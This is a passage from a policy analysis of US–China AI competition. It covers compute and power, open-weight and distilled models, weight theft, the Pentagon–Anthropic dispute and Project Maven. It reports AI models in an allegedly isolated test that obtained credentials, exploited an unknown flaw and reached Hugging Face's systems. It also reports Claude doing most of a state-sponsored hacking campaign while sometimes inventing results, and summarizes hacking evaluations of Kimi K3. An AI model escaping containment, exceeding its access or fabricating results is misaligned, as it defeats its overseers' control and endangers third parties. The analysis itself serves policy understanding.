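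His other reasons concern China's government and economy. Beijing restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants companies to buy domestic ones, so American controls are not the only thing keeping foreign chips out. The leaders of Chinese AI companies also know what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after regulators cracked down on the technology industry in 2020. Consumption is weak, unemployment is high, and China's main share index fell 12 percent in 2026 while the American market rose about 10 percent.

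The widening compute gap is a much better reason than the share prices, which could reverse within months. Wang acknowledges that the American economy has problems too. China's restrictions on Nvidia chips are more revealing, because they mean Beijing is choosing to leave some of its capacity unused. It accepts a slower start in the hope of a more secure chip supply later. This makes China's short-term prospects look worse than its resources alone would suggest, but Beijing could drop the policy much sooner than it could build a competitive chip industry.

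If Wang is right about the decade, American companies have until the mid-2030s to fix their grid. They have far less time if Washington sells China millions of chips next year, and the United States would then start to lose its lead because of the power shortage.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Both countries rely on chips from Taiwan, so a war or blockade there would cut the supply to both. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It modeled a Taiwan crisis and a broader economic split by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

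That figure describes whole economies. China could suffer more economic damage because its factories put chips into phones, cars and appliances, and many of those factories would have to slow down or stop. But the United States could lose more of its future AI compute, because the most advanced American chips come mostly from TSMC, while SMIC makes Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry.

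The United States would keep the chips it already had. If it held 72 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, it had about 14 million H100-equivalents, against China's 1.8 million. If American supply stopped completely and Huawei kept making chips at its 2026 rate of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would need about 14 years to catch up, assuming no chips wore out. Because chips do wear out, the American lead would shrink faster in a long crisis, but a blockade of a few months would hardly affect it. Huawei might not sustain its rate, since much of its memory is Korean.

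China could hurt American chipmakers by withholding materials. Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials these companies use and has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. The 5 percent could matter more than its size suggests if it includes items that nobody else can supply quickly.

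A Taiwan crisis would thus affect fielded and latent power differently. Models already in service would keep running in both countries, but the United States would be much less able to build the next generation of data centers. A measure of latent power that counted TSMC's output as American would be badly wrong from the first day.

### Why a combined score can show a false tie

It is tempting to add the layers into one score. A simple way is to divide each measure between the two countries so that their shares add up to 100, and then take the average. Four measures from the first table give this result:

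| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 29 | 71 |
| Generating capacity added since 2020 | 9 | 91 |
| AI compute | 88 | 12 |
| AI revenue | 91 | 9 |
| Average | 54 | 46 |

The average looks like a close race, but the leading country has at least 71 percent of every measure. Large Chinese leads in electricity cancel out large American leads in compute and revenue. The average also depends heavily on which measures are included. China leads by 58 to 42 if revenue is left out, while the United States leads by 69 to 31 if the capacity added since 2020 is left out. Weights chosen by experts would not remove the problem, because a surplus of one input would still make up for a shortage of another.

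Averaging makes sense when inputs can replace one another. Power and chips can replace each other to a small extent, as Horinger's inefficient hardware shows. A combined score can also give a rough idea of how many separate problems a country would have to solve, which is useful if the bottleneck might move. But it is a poor guide to what either country can run now. If China doubled its electricity generation tomorrow, the American score would fall from 54 to 51 even though China's AI compute would not change.

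## Open-weight, copied and stolen models as shortcuts

American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, even though the United States has about seven times as much compute. This is partly because a trained model is much easier to copy than a data center. A state can avoid most of the cost of developing a capability by downloading a model that its developer gives away, training its own model on a better model's answers (distillation), or stealing a model's weights. All three are faster than building a fab, but the state still needs chips to run the model.

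### What each shortcut delivers

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The most important recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026, and released for download on July 27. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and reports scores close to those of the best American models of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, K3 scored 88.3 percent, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was weaker on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, scoring 23.4 percent against 28.6 and 32.3 for the other two.

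Anyone who downloads K3 has a working model immediately and can keep it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can cut off a customer. Moonshot also released code for fast processing, for communication between chips and for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

Moonshot has not released K3's training data. NVIDIA, which offers K3 to its own customers, lists the size of the data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a full account of its data. Without the data, a state that has K3 can run and adapt the model but can't repeat its training.

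Adapting K3 takes fairly little training. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, gave K3 twelve hours of extra training and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. The starting score is oddly low for such a strong model, so the run is better evidence that outsiders can retrain K3 than that they can improve on it.

Distillation gives the copier less at first. The copier collects many answers from a better model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It needs a decent model to start from, chips to train it and engineers who know what to ask. In return, it saves a lot of research and ends up with a model it knows how to develop further. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the technique itself is legitimate.

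A thief gets an exact copy of a model, possibly one that the developer hasn't released. But stolen weights come without support or updates, and the thief may have to rewrite the software that runs them.

| Route | What the state gets at once | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A working model, often with some code and a technical report | Chips, engineers, training data |
| Distillation | Examples of a better model's answers | Chips, engineers, a model to train |
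| Theft | An exact copy, perhaps of an unreleased model | Chips, engineers, training data, the developer's software |

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before anyone could download the model. They published the results on July 23, 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

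One test was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, and the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is the ability to run any code on the target machine, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

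The other test was a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

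One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, since it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route the designers had built in. K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the institutes could run.

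The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A public American model would often refuse, so for an ordinary criminal the gap between it and K3 is smaller than the test suggests. But the test was probably the right one for comparing states, since an American agency might well get a version without those safeguards.

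The results were out of date within three months. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the new model solved 81 percent of the tasks, up from 33.3 percent for K3, even though Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A version trained with this material solved 90.5 percent. Moonshot still places K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models.

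A downloaded model can be partly latent power. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training. So a state that downloaded K3 in July already had the foundation of a far better hacking model, but it would have needed compute and skilled people to build that model.

### How many chips a copy needs

A copy of a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it:

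chips for one copy ≥ size of the weights ÷ memory per chip

K3 stores most of its parameters in four bits (half a byte) each, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone require 20 H100s, and the model needs more memory for the conversations it is handling.

The cloud company Hyperstack ran a copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which it rents out for a total of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a popular open-source program, recommends at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and several groups of that size for real traffic. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more chips, but the hosting company Northflank treats that as advice for a busy service, not a minimum.

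Almost any state can afford to run an existing model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that small and middle powers can control the running of models but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

One copy of K3 can serve many people. The model has 896 specialized parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token, so each token uses about 104 billion parameters, or 4 percent of the total. All the parameters still have to be in memory, so serving the first user is expensive, but adding the next few hundred costs very little.

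The number of chips needed to serve a whole government depends mostly on what officials do with the model. LMSYS got up to 2,633 tokens a second from each chip running K3, which is about 76 million tokens in an eight-hour day. The table assumes a million officials who all work the same eight hours. The first row is a guess at light use. The other two use Epoch AI's range for the tokens GPT-5 needed to match a day of human software work. The power figures assume chips like those at OpenAI's Abilene site, where a gigawatt supplies about 340,000 chips.

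| Use per official | Tokens per official per day | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and short drafts | 20,000 | About 260 | Under 1 MW |
| A day of software work, low estimate | 800,000 | About 10,600 | 31 MW |
| A day of software work, high estimate | 8 million | About 105,000 | 310 MW |

These numbers are probably too low, because they come from a test of maximum speed that keeps every chip busy, while real demand comes in bursts. A government also has secret networks that it must keep separate, and each needs its own copy of the model. If it has 50 of them, it needs at least 400 GB300s, however few people use each network.

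Giving every official a chatbot therefore takes little compute, but giving each one the equivalent of a full-time digital worker, as in the last row, would take about 270,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than three times the compute at Huawei's Horinger data center and roughly 15 percent of all the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

K3's license may also matter to a government that wants a contractor to do the work. According to Interconnected, companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can sell K3 as a cloud service. Nearly every large cloud provider is over that limit.

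### How far open models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. The lag runs from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The index puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release | Days behind on December 3, 2026 |
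|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 | 177 |

K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, is the best open-weight model. It scores 337 on the index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which was released on December 1 and scores 323. The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier shows no steady trend, since Llama 3.1 was about as close to the frontier in 2024 as K3.1 Pro was this November.

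An open-weight model's lag is smallest at release and grows by a day each day until a better open model replaces it. Moonshot's K3 was 95 days behind at release, and the weights for K3.1 Pro came out 100 days later. A state that always ran Moonshot's newest open model would have been 95 to 195 days behind during that period, and nearly five months behind on average.

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so by this measure the best of them can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek estimated in its V4 report that the model was three to six months behind.

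The lag in hacking seems to be longer. Epoch AI's Barry put GLM-5.3's lag at 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag may be shrinking. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British institute had found a smaller gap this year than before.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. In July, for example, K3 matched the best closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but was far behind them on the hardest part of ExploitBench. Raschka's method covers only released models, so the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

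### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

In June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had carried out 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of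 distilling models*, 2026), and Google had documented similar attempts against Gemini (Just Security).

The American government has sided with the American AI companies. The White House accused China of industrial-scale theft in April, and on September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It names six Chinese companies that have extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

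| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens since 2024 |
| September | Anthropic | Seven laboratories | 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign |
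| September | OpenAI | Moonshot | "Wide-scale" |

Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might produce as many, which is part of the reason companies find distillation hard to stop. Toner (2026) pointed out in Senate testimony in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. The three that Anthropic named in February had not responded by the time TechInformed covered the story. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

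The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property (TechRadar, 2026). Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

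Anthropic has an interest in the matter. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai notes that the February announcement also served as an argument for chip export controls. But Anthropic can see its own records, and three companies and several government agencies have made similar accusations. The campaigns very likely happened, though that doesn't show how much they achieved.

### How much distillation explains

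The joint advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made the more modest claim that theft is part of the reason for China's rapid progress. The disclosures don't show which claim is right. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they give the number of exchanges but not how much the copying contributed.

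Pre-training a frontier model takes trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens can't have replaced it. But they could matter a great deal in post-training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model how to work through a long task. Anthropic's September report describes Chinese laboratories as seeking this kind of ability, including coding and tool use.

K3 also contains a lot of work that Moonshot could not have copied from the answers of a rival model such as Claude. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes an attention mechanism that processes very long inputs more efficiently, and training exercises in 51 million small virtual computers. Moonshot says K3's architecture gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as the earlier K2's.

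The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak exploit results. This is plausible because a copier can only learn from answers it receives, and American models often decline hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks on Moonshot's own coding test, which includes some security tasks. But Moonshot more than doubled its exploit score in three months with K3.1 Pro, which counts against this explanation. Moonshot attributes the new model's general gains to more post-training, so K3 may have had too little of it.

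The lags don't settle the question either. Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and Meta, which made it, had plenty of chips and no obvious need to copy anyone. So a company can achieve a short lag without distillation, at least if it has a lot of compute. Moonshot has much less, which makes its 64-day lag harder to explain without distillation, though the White House has also accused it of using banned Nvidia chips.

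Only the accused companies could run a proper experiment, which would train the same model with and without the copied answers. The next best evidence will come from the American companies' attempts to block the campaigns. If they succeed and the lag grows to a year, distillation was probably very important. For now, distillation probably saves Chinese companies some months on each model and a good deal of money, but they could probably build strong models without it.

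### Stolen weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) became the standard account of how model weights could be stolen and protected. It described 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It concluded that companies would need to invest much more over several years to reach the highest level.

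Companies have improved their security since then, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model at the time. These were aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, rather than the state attackers who matter most when comparing states.

In July 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts K3 and many other open models. The incident did not involve theft of OpenAI's weights, but a company that wrongly believes its test environment is sealed may misjudge other barriers too.

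The best-known cases of model weights getting out were leaks by people who had permission to use them, not espionage. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

States have tried to obtain other AI secrets. American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, a case mentioned in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The files described Google's AI supercomputers and the software that runs them. Such knowledge may be worth more than weights in the long run because it helps a company build its next model. Yusuf Mahmood warned in testimony to a House committee that Chinese companies and state-backed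 operatives are using increasingly aggressive methods.

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model, but that is only weak evidence that none has. A thief would want to keep using the model quietly, and the victim might not notice the theft or might not disclose it.

Better models could also make theft easier. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, some of them technology companies. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. Today's models are much better at hacking, though defenders can use them too.

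### What a model lead is worth

If rivals can have a similar model within months, a lead in models may be worth nothing. A Google engineer made a version of this argument in a memo that leaked in 2023, saying the company had "no moat". Investors share this worry. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) asks how well a company can defend its lead against copying from China, and Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that models will become a commodity.

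The argument is right for purposes that don't require the best model in the world. A small state that wants to translate documents, write software or find flaws in its own networks can get most of what it wants from K3.1 Pro, and it will never lose that ability. The same is true of a state or criminal group that wants to attack poorly defended networks. Once an open model is good enough for those attacks, having a more advanced model no longer protects the victims.

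A lead of a few months can matter a lot between rivals. In July 2026, the best closed models could turn about half of the ExploitBench flaws into full control of a machine, while the best open model could do this with none of them. A country that alone has such an ability for several months can find and repair the flaws in its own systems first, or exploit those in its rival's. It can also use the better model to speed up its research on the next one.

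An even stronger reply is that copies need compute to run. If China had a perfect copy of every American model, the United States could still run about seven times as many instances. That advantage would matter little for tasks that need a single good answer, such as designing one weapon component, but a great deal for tasks where more work brings more results, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws.

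Distillation also leaves the copier dependent on the leader. It works only while customers can use the better model, and a company that trains on another model's answers will find it hard to overtake that model. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, rivals could no longer distill those models, and theft would be the only shortcut left. But the companies would lose a lot of revenue, and their own government and allies would need another way to get access.

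Theft could eliminate the lag, but only temporarily. A stolen model falls behind newer ones from the day it is stolen, at the same rate as a downloaded model, unless the thief can steal the next version or has the compute to improve the stolen one.

A lead in models is therefore worth something as long as the leader keeps renewing it and uses it quickly. Speed matters to the follower as well. If a government had started preparing K3.1 Pro for service on the day its weights came out and needed six months, its officials would be using a model about eight months behind the frontier of released models. A rival that took a year to put the best American model into service would be further behind.

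## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the step from model to use

American companies train the world's best models, but the American government can't use a model until it has bought, approved and installed it. The government can also lose a model it already has. In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems because the company would not accept the Pentagon's terms. Replacing Claude took about seven months, even though other American companies had strong models to offer.

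### The limits Anthropic wanted

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new platform for commercial models, and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude.

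Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal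 designation followed on March 3, under two laws.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports identify as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The administration also held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended this position, arguing that a military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

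Anthropic answered that it could not interfere, because a model doesn't change once the Pentagon has installed it and Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could choose not to buy Claude if it disliked the terms.

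The Pentagon's fear is more reasonable for future models than for the one it already had installed. Anthropic couldn't change that model, but it trains every new version of Claude, and a military that wants to stay near the frontier needs new versions. The same is true of OpenAI and Google, though, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

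### Two courts and two laws

In California on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. One of the two laws defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to do either. She concluded that the government was illegally punishing the company for its public criticism. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying that they were "very close" to a deal. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

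The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one against Anthropic on September 25. It applied the other law, passed in 2018, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

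Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists manipulation alongside sabotage, so she thought it covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They differ more seriously on why the government acted. For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, since it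 has reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

The precedent could affect which models the government can get in future. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that technology companies now face more risk in working with the military. Some may stay away, while others may accept the Pentagon's terms and so give it more freedom to use their models.

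### What a model needs after training

In early March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off them (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5. The Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정 2026) attributes the delay to Claude being built into several systems.

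The Pentagon may have lost little by replacing Anthropic's AI. Michael said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to play down any trouble, but Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

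Seven months is a fairly good result, because the Pentagon had other American suppliers, working networks and experienced users. A foreign government that lost access to American models might have none of these. Fielding a model for the first time involves more steps:

| Requirement | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Permission for each kind of use | Months of talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic ended without a deal |
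| Security clearance | Vetting the company | 18 months for Anthropic's Top Secret clearance |
| Secure networks | Approval to run on government systems | Claude's approval for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025 |
| Procurement | A budget and a contract | The $200 million agreement of July 2025 |
| Data | Access to records and sensors | Labeled drone video for the Maven system |
| Integration | Connecting the model to other software | Claude inside Maven |
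| Testing | Checking each new version before use | Tests by cloud companies and the Pentagon |
| Trained users | Staff who know what to ask and what to check | Courses on building AI agents for sailors in Hawaii |

Some of these steps can run in parallel, but testing starts again with every new model, so part of the delay keeps coming back.

Poor integration can make a good model much less useful. One American official told Vincent that he could do work in 20 minutes at home with Claude that took him four hours on government systems. He blamed the systems because GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect the model to his inbox. This is one person's impression, and a twelvefold difference is unlikely to be typical, but even a threefold difference would matter more than a few months' lead in models.

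Agencies of the same government can also differ in which AI models they can use. Anthropic announced a limited release of its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity in April 2026. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it weeks after the department labeled the company a risk. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that other agencies also wanted Mythos but were waiting for the White House to tell them whether they could use it.

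### Maven from 2017 to the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because it was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. People first had to label many thousands of images to train the software. Units in the Middle East began using the first version that December. In 2018, after employees protested, Google, one of the contractors, decided not to renew its contract. Palantir later became the main supplier, and Maven grew into a system that combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose targets.

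*Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps made Maven useful. Starting in 2020, the corps ran repeated exercises in which soldiers tried the software and engineers changed it in response. The corps eventually estimated that about 20 people could do targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In May 2024 the Army signed a $480 million contract to extend Maven to several major commands, and a year later Maven had more than 20,000 users.

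Maven therefore took less than eight months to reach its first users and seven to eight years to reach wide use. The longer period was probably not all delay in adoption, because the technology also improved greatly during it. The original project, for example, did not include large language models.

The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on February 28, the day after Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. Maven reportedly still ran Claude. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" but said that humans made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

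One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and Maven's part in it is disputed. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

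A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate measures only how fast the system works. Many officers can review targets at the same time, so the rate alone doesn't prove that the reviews were careless. If the intelligence about the school was out of date, a better model might not have prevented the strike without newer data.

### Horowitz on adoption capacity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argues that how soon a military adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the organization has to change to use it. Costs are lower when a military can buy commercial technology. Change is easier for an organization that defines its main job broadly, spends money on experiments and is too young to have built up many internal opponents of change.

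Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and a great deal of organizational change. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of carriers in the Second World War. Suicide bombing is cheap but also requires a great deal of organizational change. Horowitz finds that newer militant groups adopted it more readily than older ones with established methods.

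AI models are closer to the second case. Nearly any defense ministry can afford to run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, so Horowitz's theory implies that organizational differences will matter more than money. It also implies that a small, new force might adopt AI faster than the Pentagon. That advantage would shrink if the most useful systems ran thousands of digital workers at once, because the compute would then be expensive.

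The theory's weakness is that organizational capacity is hard to measure in advance. The Pentagon's age and size suggest slow adoption, but a small team within it fielded Maven's first version in months. An analyst who looked only at the whole department would have missed that team's capacity.

### Ding on invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, matter more to a country's rise than dominance of the newest industries, the explanation many scholars favor. In his account, these technologies raise productivity only as they spread through many industries over decades, and the countries that gain most have plenty of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology, even if foreigners invented much of it.

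One of his cases is the industrial competition between 1870 and 1914. German companies dominated the chemical industry and made nearly 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. American science was weaker, but American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates provide a simple test:

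| Country | Output per person, 1870 (1990 dollars) | Output per person, 1913 (1990 dollars) | Growth in output per person | Growth in population | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,445 | 5,301 | 2.2 times | 2.4 times | 5.3 times |
| Germany | 1,839 | 3,648 | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |
| Britain | 3,190 | 4,921 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |

The result partly supports Ding. The United States started a third richer than Germany and still grew slightly faster per person, and it overtook Britain. But German output per person grew almost as quickly as American, so Germany can't have lost much by leading in chemicals while spreading machine tools more slowly. Most of the difference in total output came from population. If the American population had grown only as fast as the German one, the American economy would have grown about 3.6-fold, against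 3.3-fold for Germany. These figures fit Ding's argument, which is about productivity, but a state's military potential also depends on its total size.

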